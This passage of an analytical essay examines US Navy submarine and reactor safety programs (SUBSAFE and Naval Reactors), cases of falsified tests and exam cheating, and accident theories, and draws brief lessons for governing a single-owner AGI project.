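Because the overhaul lasts longer than six months, NAVSEA's safety office sends a team for a *certification audit*, which examines one submarine. The auditors sample records from all the SUBSAFE work and inspect some of the installed equipment. They also pick at least three critical components and trace each one through its whole history. If they pick the new valve and find an unsigned test form, they write up the fault. The yard may then have to repeat the test before the crew can start its dockside rehearsal for going to sea.

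The other kind of audit, a *functional audit*, examines an organization. Auditors visit each shipyard, design office, fleet command and contractor that does SUBSAFE work to see whether its procedures meet the rules and its people follow them. In this case, they might discover that the yard's confusing test forms had led to dozens of missing signatures, including this one.

If the same valve had failed during a two-month repair period, the yard and the fleet would have audited the work without NAVSEA's auditors. NAVSEA would have relied on its next functional audit of the yard to judge whether such checks were adequate.

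NAVSEA also has to know who is doing SUBSAFE work, and in 1996 it began issuing a list of authorized organizations. Jess Schrum, who took over NAVSEA's safety office in 1993, recalls in *USS Thresher Lest We Forget* that the list was meant to close a gap at Electric Boat, where some SUBSAFE work went through other Navy contracting offices and so escaped audit and certification. This is one official's memory, but it suggests that some work could still avoid the program's checks more than 30 years after the program began.

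### Who can stop a certification

When the valve's file and thousands of others are complete, the program manager presents the case for certification to a senior official. Representatives of the technical authority and the safety office must attend and agree. Each of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem, and the official must hear any dissenting opinions. The submarine then goes out for sea trials, after which NAVSEA holds another review before allowing unrestricted operations.

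Under SUBSAFE, the safety office can keep a finished submarine at the pier. NASA's team thought this also protected the office from budget cuts, since the Navy can't use a submarine without the office's approval. NR's reactor safety section doesn't have this power, because the director can overrule it.

The three parties are less separate at the top. For submarines already in service, the program manager and the safety office both reported to NAVSEA's deputy commander for submarines, who was also the certifying official. The program executive officer certified new submarines, but in 2002 the same rear admiral held both jobs. He was responsible for delivering new submarines, supporting those in service, supervising the safety office and signing the certificates. The technical authority's representative at a certification also came from his directorate, so anyone who objected might have to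 contradict his own boss. Only the final authority over technical requirements sat in another part of NAVSEA, under a different admiral.

There is little public evidence of how often anyone has used the power to stop. NASA's team watched functional audits at Electric Boat and the Navy office that supervises it, so its report rests on more direct observation than its later report on NR. But the Navy's lead on the study came from the safety office itself, and the Navy reviewed the report and suggested wording.

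NAVSEA also tries to motivate people to use this power. Its headquarters staff who work on submarines must attend annual training about Thresher. They watch a video about the boat and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened. The training has also covered Challenger and a 1988 fire aboard USS Bonefish, which SUBSAFE's rules would not have addressed.

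Neither Sullivan nor NASA measures whether this changes how people work. Schrum's recollections suggest that the emotional lesson may have lasted better than the technical one. When he joined NR's office at Portsmouth in 1981, his superiors gave him a three-inch binder of Rickover's writings and expected him to quote from it. He arrived at the SUBSAFE office 12 years later and found widespread misconceptions about the program and only a very brief history in its manual. Much of the rest of that history was classified and locked in a safe.

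The court's records can now fill some of that gap. In USNI News' *Panel* (2021), Bryant says that submarine safety instructors can finally use the documents in the classroom. If they do, students will learn that the pipe joint failure in the usual account is only the Navy's best guess.

### Whether safety needs its own office

SUBSAFE and NR take opposite approaches to separating safety checks from other work. For flooding, one NAVSEA office sets the technical requirements and another checks that people meet them. For reactors, NR does both. NASA reports that NR prefers to make safety part of everyone's work rather than "segregating it into separate groups."

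The loss of Thresher gives some support to NR's side. Rickover was so concerned about brazed joints that he had them all replaced with welded ones in the reactor plant and in pipes passing through the reactor compartment. The Bureau of Ships had also received reports of brazed joints failing, but it left brazed joints in the rest of the boat. So on the same submarine, the organization that built safety into its ordinary engineering work dealt with the problem more thoroughly. Rickover emphasized such differences when he testified to Congress, and Callaghan concludes that he persuaded the committee to regard his system as the standard for submarine development.

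The Navy gradually built up a system of separate offices rather than putting Rickover in charge of the whole submarine or giving someone else similar authority over the non-nuclear parts. What happened at Portsmouth explains why that was reasonable. The yard's quality assurance staff measured the joints, reported a bad result and asked permission to look further, but managers, whose submarine was behind schedule, refused. The court wanted the quality assurance division to report directly to the yard's commander, but he already knew about the joints. An outside office that could withhold the boat's certificate would have had a much better chance of changing the decision.

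NR's system might also have caught the problem, since its field offices write to the director without going through the shipyard. Under either system, the 13.8% figure would have reached someone other than the managers who wanted to finish the job. The NR director, though, would have had to weigh it against his own duty to deliver the submarine. A good director might have ordered more tests faster than any committee, but one under enough pressure could have made the same decision as the yard.

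The fast pumps and the steam rule show the danger of relying on the director alone. In 1961 NR had safety-minded engineers and an exacting leader, and they still approved procedures that made a deep-diving submarine harder to save. A separate safety office would not necessarily have caught the mistake, because SUBSAFE's auditors check work against existing requirements, and here the requirement itself was wrong. Finding the mistake took someone who understood both the reactor and the rest of the boat and was willing to ask what would happen if the reactor shut down at 1,300 feet.

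## Failures inside the two programs

The fast pumps and the steam rule on Thresher were cases of people following bad rules. Since then, people in both programs have also broken rules and falsified records to hide it, in one case for 32 years. None of the known cases sank a submarine or damaged a reactor core, so a count of accidents omits them. They show how well NR and SUBSAFE cope when someone inside them is careless or dishonest.

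### Complacency after two safe decades

By 1984 SUBSAFE was 21 years old and the Navy had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. That year NAVSEA ordered an evaluation of the whole program to check that people were still following its rules. Sullivan told Congress that the effort grew as problems appeared. In September 1985 NAVSEA set up the independent office that now audits SUBSAFE work, and its auditors found discrepancies inside the SUBSAFE boundary. Breakdowns in SUBSAFE components raised further doubts about the quality of the work. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of experienced submarine specialists to examine the facilities where it was done, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 added urgency.

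The reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success." People had begun to treat standards as goals rather than firm requirements and were lax about aspects of submarine configuration (the exact design and parts of each boat).

Sullivan gave no figures for the discrepancies, so it's hard to know how dangerous they were. NAVSEA deserves credit for looking without waiting for an accident. But SUBSAFE's audits, required since 1963, had not stopped the decline. The independent office was created only in 1985, 22 years after SUBSAFE began, although it looks like one of the program's founding principles. It therefore can't explain the program's clean record before 1985, and compliance was poor during part of that period.

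### Falsified water tests on USS Hampton

The crew of a nuclear submarine regularly tests the water that cools the reactor, because the wrong chemistry can gradually damage the plant. In 2007, during a routine examination near the end of USS Hampton's deployment in the Pacific, examiners from its squadron discovered that sailors had skipped these tests and filled in the logs anyway. The Herald's *Sailors skipped nuclear sub safety checks* reported that sailors had not done the tests for more than a month and that the Navy had punished six people.

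Fox News reported that the full investigation found the crew had falsified weekly chemical tests as far back as November 2006, about ten months before the boat came home, and had cheated on officer advancement exams. The Navy disciplined 11 officers and sailors and dismissed the captain and the chief engineer. It found no damage to the reactor core.

### Exam cheating from Hartford to Charleston

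The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Culture Problem Surfaces From the Deep* (2010) quotes an article by Christopher Brownfield, a former submarine officer, about an earlier case of cheating on USS Hartford. Brownfield failed his nuclear qualification exam despite five months of study. His second exam came with the answer key, which he handed back, and he failed again. A colleague told him that none of the other officers had passed honestly. He complained to the ship's engineer and second-in-command, who did nothing, and he passed on his fifth attempt. He also wrote that senior members of the crew had falsified his scores to avoid attention from headquarters.

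Brownfield later taught at the Navy's submarine school, where he heard similar stories from members of about a dozen crews. This is secondhand evidence from a critic with a book to sell. But in September 2010 NR's director, Admiral Kirkland Donald, emailed the Chief of Naval Operations about the allegations and said that NR still had "occasional events" showing it had not solved the problem. The Christian Science Monitor published parts of the email in *Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'*.

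Two months later, the Navy removed the captain of USS Memphis while it investigated 10 of his crew for tampering with answer keys. The Day's *USS Memphis commanding officer relieved of duty* (2010) reported that he had not taken part, but that the Navy blamed him for an environment that failed to uphold its standards. Sailors had received answers by email, taken tests without a supervisor present and openly asked officers for the keys. The boat lost about 10% of its crew to disciplinary measures. One crew member complained that cheating was common throughout the submarine force. The Atlantic submarine force's inspector general investigated and found the claim unsubstantiated, though Brownfield said no naval investigator had ever contacted him.

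The largest known cheating case was at NR's training site in Charleston, South Carolina, where experienced sailors taught students on a reactor aboard a converted submarine. Instructors had to pass a written exam to become an engineering watch supervisor, one of 11 positions on the team that runs the reactor. Sometime before 2007, someone copied the master file of answers. Burns (2014) reported in *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* that the file held all 600 answers to the exam's five versions. Instructors shared it by personal email and thumb drive, along with a number showing which version to expect. The site used the five versions in a predictable order and had barely changed the questions since 2004, although its written rules required frequent changes.

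The cheating lasted at least seven years, until a sailor reported it in February 2014. Investigators implicated 78 people, but NR's director, Admiral John Richardson, later exonerated 32 of them. The Navy expelled 34, suspended the punishment of two and kept 10 suspected ringleaders under criminal investigation. NR tightened its control of the exams, and Richardson said he was strengthening ethics training and easing the pressure on instructors.

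NR's unified authority had both good and bad effects here. At a press briefing two days after the sailor's report, Richardson took full responsibility and said, "This is mine to investigate and to correct" (Department of Defense, 2014). The training reactors were already shut down for maintenance, and he refused to let them restart until he was satisfied with the corrections. Nobody had to work out which agency was in charge. But the same office had set the standards, kept its own representatives on the site and missed the cheating for seven years. The captains of Hampton and Memphis lost their jobs, while the only officer Richardson corrected at Charleston got a verbal warning for poor oversight of the exams. That may have been fair, since investigators concluded that commanders hadn't known about the cheating, but Richardson was partly judging his own program.

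### False steel tests and improper welds

Bradken, the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarines, runs a foundry in Tacoma, Washington. Shipbuilders use its castings in hulls, so the steel has to be strong and tough enough to survive a collision. From 1985 to 2017 the foundry's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, changed failing test results to passing ones for steel that went into 30 submarines. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) puts the total at more than 240 batches, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy.

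The fraud began in the year NAVSEA created its independent safety office, and it continued through more than three decades of the office's audits. It ended in May 2017, when an employee in the foundry's laboratory noticed altered test cards. Bradken told the Navy about the discrepancies but then suggested that they weren't the result of fraud. The company later admitted that its misleading statements had hindered the Navy's efforts to reduce the risk, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). Under its agreement with prosecutors, Bradken installed a laboratory record system with controls against fraud and agreed to describe its mistakes in a trade publication. Thomas received a 30-month prison sentence.

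The most recent case involves Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, the only yard that builds US aircraft carriers and one of two that build submarines. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that Navy Secretary Carlos Del Toro learned on September 24, 2024 that some of the yard's welders had not followed required procedures. The yard's president suspected that some had knowingly violated them. Ziezulewicz (2024), in *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work*, reported that the Navy was reviewing at least 23 other ships and that the bad welds were not on components that affect safety or operations. Janes reported that the company told investors fewer than two dozen welders were involved.

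The Navy sent its own experts to the yard and asked the Justice Department to look into possible false claims, but it doesn't appear to have published a final account. Early figures in such cases can be too low. On Hampton, the reported period of falsified tests grew from about one month to about ten months. At Charleston, the Navy first estimated that 20 to 30 people were involved, but even after the exonerations, 46 had been punished or were still under criminal investigation.

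### Who found the faults

| Case | Time before discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE complacency | Unknown | A review that NAVSEA ordered |
| Hampton | About 10 months | The squadron's routine examination |
| Memphis | Unknown | Unclear from public accounts |
| Charleston | At least 7 years | A sailor's report |
| Bradken | 32 years | A laboratory employee who noticed altered cards |
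| Newport News | Unknown | Workers' reports and the yard's own quality checks |

A routine check caught one fault in less than a year, while the two that lasted longest ended because an individual noticed or spoke up. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the sample is biased against audits because a fault that auditors catch in its first week never makes the news. Still, the two long cases show that regular audits can miss the same fraud for many years.

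At Charleston, one such check had been running for about four months when the sailor came forward. NR had asked the Navy's inspector general to examine how it trained and tested people. Richardson said at the briefing that the sailor came forward of his own accord.

The known durations for Hampton, Charleston and Bradken add up to about 40 years, so an average of about one major concealed fault was under way at any time between 1985 and 2024. For part of 2007 there were apparently three. This counts only frauds that somebody discovered. The average number of hidden faults at any moment equals the rate at which they begin multiplied by how long they last. If a fraud like Bradken's started only once every 15 years and lasted 30, the Navy would usually have two it didn't know about.

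The 2016 audit of NR's land-based facilities, by contrast, found weaknesses that nobody had hidden. NR had identified gaps in its safety documents in 2011 and openly left some of them for later. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General noted, for example, that NR's safety assessments covered radiation exposure at the edge of a site, while the department's standard also required analysis of the consequences within the site. Even so, NR compared well with the department's Los Alamos laboratory. In 2010 the same office had reported that Los Alamos had not updated or fully implemented its safety analyses for 5 of 14 nuclear facilities, and in 2015 it was still finding serious problems there.

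The audit is evidence in NR's favor, but not evidence that NR is free of the kind of fault found on Hampton. The auditors read policies, safety analyses and earlier inspection reports, compared them with federal rules, and interviewed officials and the person who had complained. An audit like this can find a missing document, but it would be very unlikely to find a false entry in an otherwise complete one.

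### When the signed record is false

SUBSAFE's requirement for objective quality evidence is good at catching missing tests, such as those on Thresher's pipe joints. It protects much less against tests that someone ran and then misreported, because a forged record satisfies the requirement.

The Navy had less warning about Bradken's steel than about Thresher's joints. The shipyard's managers knew that about 14% of the tested joints were substandard and could have ordered more tests. Nobody using Bradken's castings knew that about half the batches had failed, and thorough paperwork gave them a reason not to check. The fraud also exposed 30 submarines to the same risk, because Thomas controlled the test results for a whole product line, while a careless welder weakens only individual joints.

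A second signature helps only if the second person is honest and looks at the object itself. In 2019 a man whom Newport News had hired to inspect welds on submarines and carriers pleaded guilty to making a false statement (Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, *Former NNS Inspector Plead Guilty to Falsely Certifying Welds*, 2019). He was supposed to independently check the welder's work, and anyone who read only his record would have believed that he had.

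Independent retesting would have been a much stronger defense against Thomas. With half the batches falsified, if the Navy had taken its own samples from five randomly chosen batches and its tests reliably reproduced the foundry's failures, it would have had about a 97% chance of catching at least one falsified batch. Such tests cost money, and a sample has to come from the actual casting. But the Navy ended up spending nearly $14 million, including 50,000 hours of engineering work, to assess the parts and the danger to the submarines.

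The records were still valuable after the discovery. The Navy keeps objective quality evidence for the life of each submarine, which presumably helped it trace the castings and decide which ones to monitor. Without such records, the Navy might have learned of the fraud but not known which boats to worry about.

### Whether harsh standards encouraged silence

Former officers blamed the cheating on exams that had become too hard. They told the Associated Press that captains competing to show how proficient their crews were had made the tests harder and less relevant to the job. Old Salt Blog's *Cheating Scandal on Submarine USS Memphis* quotes Brownfield as claiming he knew nobody on Hartford who could have passed on the first try without cheating.

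This explanation fits Hartford and perhaps Memphis, but it doesn't explain Hampton's water tests, which were routine rather than difficult. The Charleston instructors Richardson interviewed complained of a stressful workplace and thought they were unlikely to get caught. Thomas seems to have had a different motive. The judge called her fraud "a crime of pride and ego" and thought she believed she knew better than the people who set the standards. A demanding standard can tempt people to cheat, especially if they think it is pointless, but weak security and tedious work can be enough.

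There is better evidence that harsh penalties kept people quiet. *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) reports that investigators proved 32 people at Charleston had known of the scheme, seven of whom said they had feared repercussions for reporting it. Richardson had said at the briefing that anyone caught in an integrity violation was removed from the program and generally from the Navy.

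NR treats honest mistakes much more gently than cheating, as it did with the student who pulled the wrong fuses. The distinction is reasonable, because a crew can't operate a reactor safely if its members lie to each other. But it leaves someone who has cheated once with little to gain by confessing, and a colleague who wants to stop the cheating may have to end several friends' careers.

Fear also helped end the scheme. Richardson first described the sailor who reported it as someone who had recognized that cheating was wrong. The investigators later said that news of an exam scandal at an Air Force missile base had also made him more worried about getting caught, enough "to outweigh the group behavior of his peers." The penalties had mostly given people a reason to stay quiet, but they had some of their intended effect once he thought discovery was likely.

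An organization might therefore do better to raise the chance of detection and punish people less if they come forward early. The Newport News case is some evidence for this. WTKR reported that the company's president publicly thanked the workers who had reported themselves or called its hotline. But she thanked them afterward, so this can't explain why they spoke up.

### Whether the safety margins worked

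Defenders of the two programs can reply that these failures show the system working. Both programs are designed on the assumption that some people will make mistakes or lie, so they rely on several checks and on parts stronger than normal use requires. Hampton's reactor core was undamaged. The Justice Department did not allege that any hull with Bradken's steel had failed. The sailors who cheated at Charleston also had to pass an oral exam before three people and a practical exam on the job, and they would have to qualify again when they returned to the fleet.

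This is a strong reply, and it explains why such widespread misconduct did so little visible harm. But it depends on the checks failing independently. Suppose each of three checks misses one unqualified operator in ten. If the checks are independent, one such operator in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 2% of ships have a culture so poor that none of the checks works, about one in 50 gets through, roughly 20 times as many. Hampton's crew falsified water tests and cheated on exams during the same period, so at least two safeguards were failing on one ship.

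The defense is harder to assess for steel because toughness matters most in a serious collision, which a boat may never have. In The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen*, a Navy admiral and Electric Boat's SUBSAFE director both credit the program with bringing USS San Francisco home after it hit an undersea mountain in 2005. But San Francisco entered service in 1981, before Thomas began falsifying tests, so its survival isn't evidence that a hull built with her substandard castings would withstand such an impact.

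Hidden faults can also make later decisions unsafe. In the earlier example of the valve with a slightly thin wall, NAVSEA's expert could grant a waiver after calculating that the metal was still strong enough. If the supplier had falsified the strength test, the calculation would be wrong, and the expert would be giving up a margin that the valve didn't have. A monopoly AGI project would be even more exposed, because engineers can cut up a casting and measure its strength, but nobody has a comparably reliable way to measure the margin left in an AI system's safeguards.

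## What theories of accidents predict about a single owner

Most of the hidden faults in the two Navy programs did no visible harm. Social scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether a well-run organization can prevent such faults from combining into a disaster or only postpone one. Both sides' theories have implications for single ownership, though neither side set out to judge it.

### Perrow and the accidents nobody foresees

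The sociologist Charles Perrow developed *normal accident theory* after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways the designers didn't expect and the operators may not recognize. Tight coupling means that one event quickly triggers the next, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow argued that in such a system, small failures will eventually combine into a large one that nobody foresaw. He called these accidents normal because they come from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

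Thresher's loss looks like this kind of accident whichever explanation is right, since several separate faults combined within minutes.

Engineers usually guard against small failures by adding backups, but Perrow thought backups could add complexity and encourage people to take risks. Challenger's booster joint had a second O-ring as a backup. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that the first ring's failure led the second to fail, and that confidence in the backup had contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather.

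Perrow also thought that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs two conflicting kinds of management. Because it is complex, the people on the spot need freedom to work out what is going wrong, but because it is tightly coupled, they have no time to debate and need to follow rehearsed central instructions. Perrow doubted that any organization could provide both at once. A powerful single owner would presumably be better at giving instructions than at allowing freedom.

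The theory is hard to test, because a long run without accidents doesn't refute a claim that one will eventually happen. Perrow also admitted that he might have judged how complex and coupled each industry was partly from its accident rate, which would make the argument circular. Leveson and colleagues add that some of his rankings fit the facts badly. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous group, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. He ranked oil refineries as safer, though they have many accidents.

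If Perrow is right, safety depends more on the choice of machine than on who owns it. NR's stable reactors are less tightly coupled than they could have been, which may explain part of its safety record regardless of how it is managed.

### Organizations that seldom fail

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, started from the opposite observation, that some dangerous organizations hardly ever have serious accidents. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began the research in the mid-1980s, and that Karl Weick soon joined them. They spent many hours watching people work in air traffic control, on aircraft carriers at sea and in nuclear power plants. According to their *high-reliability theory*, an organization can avoid most system accidents if it has very skilled people, overlapping checks, a habit of learning from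 small errors and flexible lines of authority.

High-reliability theorists found their best example of flexible authority on aircraft carriers. La Porte writes in *Institutional Issues for Continued Space Exploration* that a high-reliability organization follows rank in routine times. When the pace picks up, the people with the most relevant skill take charge without being told to, and their seniors help them. In emergencies, the crew switches to another set of relationships, which it has practiced almost like a script. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, a study of two nuclear-powered carriers, likewise found that men at the lowest levels could make important decisions.

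This isn't direct evidence about NR, since the group's best-known naval work was on flight decks, which NR doesn't run. NR's headquarters also works rather differently, with written concurrence and a director who settles disputes. Yet *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations* (Matthews 2004), a report for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, calls NR a high-reliability organization and counts centralized technical control among NR's main strengths. If the label fits both a flight deck that delegates authority and an office that centralizes it, the label doesn't show which arrangement is safer.

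The Berkeley group also chose its cases because they had good records. Without similar organizations that failed for comparison, it is hard to know which habits produced those records. La Porte acknowledges that the findings rest mainly on three types of organization, that these are not a systematic sample, and that nobody knows how many high-reliability organizations exist.

### Culture as an answer to Perrow's dilemma

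Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender applied the debate to nuclear submarines in a 1995 article that drew on their own naval service. *Culture and High Reliability*, an episode of the Talking About Organizations podcast about the article, describes the problem that such research tries to solve. A submarine is too complicated for any small group to understand, so somebody has to bring the knowledge together centrally. But a failure can spread too fast for the crew to wait for central decisions.

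Bierly and Spender answer that culture can partly substitute for central control. If the same office selects, trains and examines every operator, a crew out of contact with headquarters will still tend to act as headquarters would want. In their view, strict hierarchy and shared culture support each other and together can make a high-risk system reliable.

This is the best theoretical argument for an owner like NR, because separate owners would find it harder to give everyone the same training and habits. But a study by former insiders of one successful program can't separate the effects of culture from those of money or reactor design. A close-knit culture can also spread bad habits, as happened with the exam cheating at Charleston.

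A shared culture may also make an organization slow to change. Bierly, Gallagher and Spender (2008), in *Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations*, say the US Navy avoided this problem in its attack submarines through a "platform strategy." It introduced new technology in modules so that innovation did not disrupt the processes that kept the boats reliable.

### Sagan's near misses

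The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using archival records of how the US military handled nuclear weapons. This should have been an easy case for the optimists, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion.

Sagan found a series of near misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring triggered the wrong one, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

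In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near the US air base at Thule, Greenland. The bomber was watching the base's missile-warning radar as a backup, so that if the base went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. If one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion near the radar, the United States would have lost contact with the base and detected a nuclear blast, as it would in a real attack.

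Sagan thought such cases supported Perrow. Leveson and colleagues reply that the cases could equally be proof of how well the system was defended. I think the right reading depends on what stopped each accident. At Thule, the bombs' conventional explosives went off, but the weapons' design prevented a nuclear explosion, so a planned defense worked. At Volk Field, the last defense was one man's quick thinking.

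Sagan's argument about learning matters more for single ownership. High-reliability writers see strong discipline and a shared outlook as sources of safety. Sagan argued that they can also produce excessive loyalty, secrecy and cover-ups. A unit that reports an accident invites blame, so it has a reason to play down what happened. Its commanders would rather blame a junior operator than admit that their procedures were wrong, and secrecy keeps other units from hearing about the problem. The organization can then draw lessons that protect its leaders but don't remove the danger.

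Later work on nuclear weapons supports him. Blair (2014), discussing Eric Schlosser's investigation of weapons accidents, writes that heavy secrecy let risks escape democratic control and even "escape notice." In *On the Brink*, a review of Schlosser's book, Sagan concludes that US nuclear policy too often seems to assume that accidents won't happen.

NR's record on reporting bad news is mixed. Guardfish's deck log left out a coolant leak, and some people at Charleston kept quiet because they feared repercussions. But people at NR's training reactors sent in thousands of reports of trivial mistakes, which suggests that not everyone was hiding bad news. Sagan's argument probably applies best to events that would embarrass a commander or end a career.

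An owner can reduce this problem by separating the people who collect reports from those who punish, as Reason (1997) recommends in *Engineering a Safety Culture*. In US aviation, NASA collects reports from pilots and the Federal Aviation Administration handles discipline. NASA received more than 30,000 reports in 1995. British Airways did something similar within one company. It promised not to punish pilots for reported incidents except in rare cases, and let only its safety unit see confidential questionnaires about human error. The rate of incident reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. A single owner could therefore copy much of this, though its staff would have to trust it to keep the collection of reports separate from punishment.

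### How standards slip without anyone lying

Safety can also decline when nobody conceals anything. Matthews describes what Scott Snook called *practical drift*. Safety rules usually address the worst case, but most working days are nothing like it, so people develop shortcuts that seem more sensible. The shortcuts work until an abnormal day, when the full procedure is necessary.

Diane Vaughan's *normalization of deviance* can happen even when everyone follows the rules. In *Changing NASA*, she explains how engineers came to accept damage to the shuttle's O-rings. The design allowed no erosion, but erosion appeared on the second flight. Engineers examined the damage, calculated that the ring could tolerate more, and approved further flights. Each approval became a precedent for the next. Some later flights had little or no erosion, which made the problem look solved, and eventually erosion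 was so common that it seemed normal. Vaughan found the same pattern in the foam strikes that preceded the loss of Columbia.

Auditors are more likely to catch practical drift than normalized deviance, because they can compare the work with the rule. NAVSEA's review in the mid-1980s found this kind of drift, with people treating SUBSAFE's standards as goals. With normalized deviance, the paperwork is in order. Suppose NAVSEA's expert approves a valve wall that is slightly too thin, then cites that decision to approve a thinner one. Both waivers would be properly signed, so an auditor might find nothing wrong. Catching the problem would take somebody willing to ask why the original specification was stricter.

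NASA was the only operator of the space shuttle, but Vaughan blames much of its slide on scarce money and on schedules it had to meet to secure its annual funding. This weakens the argument that a monopoly would be safer because it has no rivals to race.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both theories confuse reliability with safety. She and her colleagues define reliability as the probability that a component meets its specification over time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, and a system can have either property without the other.

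Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which was normal for that equipment. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines. The lander crashed although every part had worked as specified, because the designers had failed to consider how the parts would interact.

Some of what went wrong on Thresher fits this description too. The air strainers, the automatic reactor shutdown and the steam rule each made sense alone, but together they left the boat without a dependable way to climb.

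For Leveson, safety therefore means controlling the whole system so that its parts can't interact dangerously. So she is more cautious than the Berkeley group about letting people on the spot make decisions. The lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck can safely wave off a landing because the plane can circle over empty sea. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to planes taking off from another runway. Breaking off the landing reduced one danger and increased another, much as shutting down Thresher's reactor did.

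SUBSAFE is the only organization that Leveson and colleagues are confident has put safety ahead of everything else. They attribute much of this to its unusual position. Flooding that sinks a submarine also ruins its mission, so they see few conflicts between safety and other goals. The Navy also has no competitors that could put it out of business, and its failures attract less public attention than NASA's. Leveson and colleagues doubt that an organization in a different position would do as well by copying SUBSAFE unchanged.

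I think they understate the conflict. It may be small at sea, but it was real in the shipyard that put Thresher's schedule ahead of testing its pipe joints. *Designing an Effective SMS* (Leveson 2025), a tutorial on safety management systems, advises organizations to consider SUBSAFE's separation of powers and, at the least, to keep technical decisions independent of program management. That advice favors SUBSAFE's structure over NR's.

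### What follows for one powerful owner

High-reliability theory is the most favorable to a single owner, because one office can set the same standards everywhere, keep its experts for decades, and pass lessons from one site to all the others.

Normal accident theory highlights the mistakes that uniformity would spread. Suppose each reactor design has a 10% chance of containing a serious, unnoticed flaw. If a fleet uses one design, there is a 10% chance that every ship is flawed. If it uses four independent designs, that chance falls to 0.01%, but the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to 34%. Variety protects a navy that needs some of its ships to keep working. It does not help if even one accident would be intolerable, unless experience with one design reveals the flaws in another.

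In Leveson's approach, the limits of the owner's authority matter more than the number of owners. Accidents are especially likely where two organizations control parts of the same process, because each may assume the other has dealt with a problem. A single owner can prevent this, but only if it controls everything that contributes to the hazard. NR did not have that control over Thresher, since it was responsible for the reactor but not the ballast system.

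Sagan's work suggests that a single owner may be especially bad at learning from its own mistakes, because it writes the rules, investigates the accidents and controls what outsiders can read. This is compatible with the case for uniform standards, since an owner could spread good lessons quickly and still refuse to learn the embarrassing ones.

The Navy's record is too short to settle the dispute. Matthews notes that both schools consider strong safety arrangements and active managers necessary but not always sufficient.

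### The conditions for high reliability

Writers on high-reliability organizations don't claim that every organization could achieve such results. The table combines La Porte's list with the conditions he and Paula Consolini described in earlier work and compares them with the Navy programs.

| Condition | How well the Navy programs meet it |
|---|---|
| Nearly complete technical knowledge of the operation | Well for reactors; less well for Thresher's new depths |
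| Stable technology that changes slowly | Well; pressurized-water reactors since the 1950s |
| Enough money and staff, backed by agreement that failure would be very costly | Well in most periods |
| Very skilled people and continuous training | Well, apart from the cheating cases |
| Spare capacity and overlapping checks | Well, though the checks can fail together |
| Authority that moves to the most skilled people when the pace rises | Unclear; NR's headquarters is highly centralized |
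| Rewards for reporting errors, including one's own | Partly; NR is lenient about honest mistakes but not about cheating |
| Equal commitment to production and safety | In principle; schedules have sometimes won |
| Outside watchers with timely, credible information | Poorly for NR's reactors |

Technical knowledge and resources matter most, because the other conditions depend on them. An expert can't take charge in an emergency if nobody understands the machine, and an organization short of money will struggle to pay for spare capacity or constant training. Leveson and colleagues object that most dangerous technologies never meet the condition of technical knowledge, since society rarely waits for complete knowledge before using them. The Berkeley group's findings therefore give little guidance on how to run a technology that is new and changing fast, as AGI would be.

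With enough money and time, a single owner could meet most of the other conditions by itself, but it could not provide its own outside watchers. La Porte includes them because, in his account, legislators, investigating boards and other interested groups help keep a high-reliability organization reliable. So even the theory most favorable to NR does not support an owner without outside oversight.

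## How other owners of similar technology fared

If single ownership made NR safe, other single owners of similar machines should have done well too. We can test this roughly against the records of the Soviet navy and the US Army, which ran small military reactors, and of American utilities, which ran much larger ones. We can also look at how safely the US Navy navigates its ships, a job that neither NR nor SUBSAFE controls.

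### The Soviet navy

The Soviet nuclear submarine program is the closest match to the US Navy's. It ran in the same decades and for the same purpose, and most of its submarines used pressurized-water reactors. A single state designed, built, crewed and repaired the submarines, with no domestic competitor to hurry the work, yet several of the reactors had fatal accidents.

In July 1961 a primary loop leaked on the missile submarine K-19 in the North Atlantic, and one of the boat's reactors lost cooling. The boat had no backup cooling system, so the crew improvised one in the contaminated reactor compartment. Bellona (2003), a Norwegian environmental group, reports that eight men died of acute radiation sickness after doses of 50 to 60 sieverts. Those doses, equal to 5,000 to 6,000 rem, were at least a thousand times the yearly limit NR adopted in 1967. The navy towed the boat home, repaired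 it and kept it in service.

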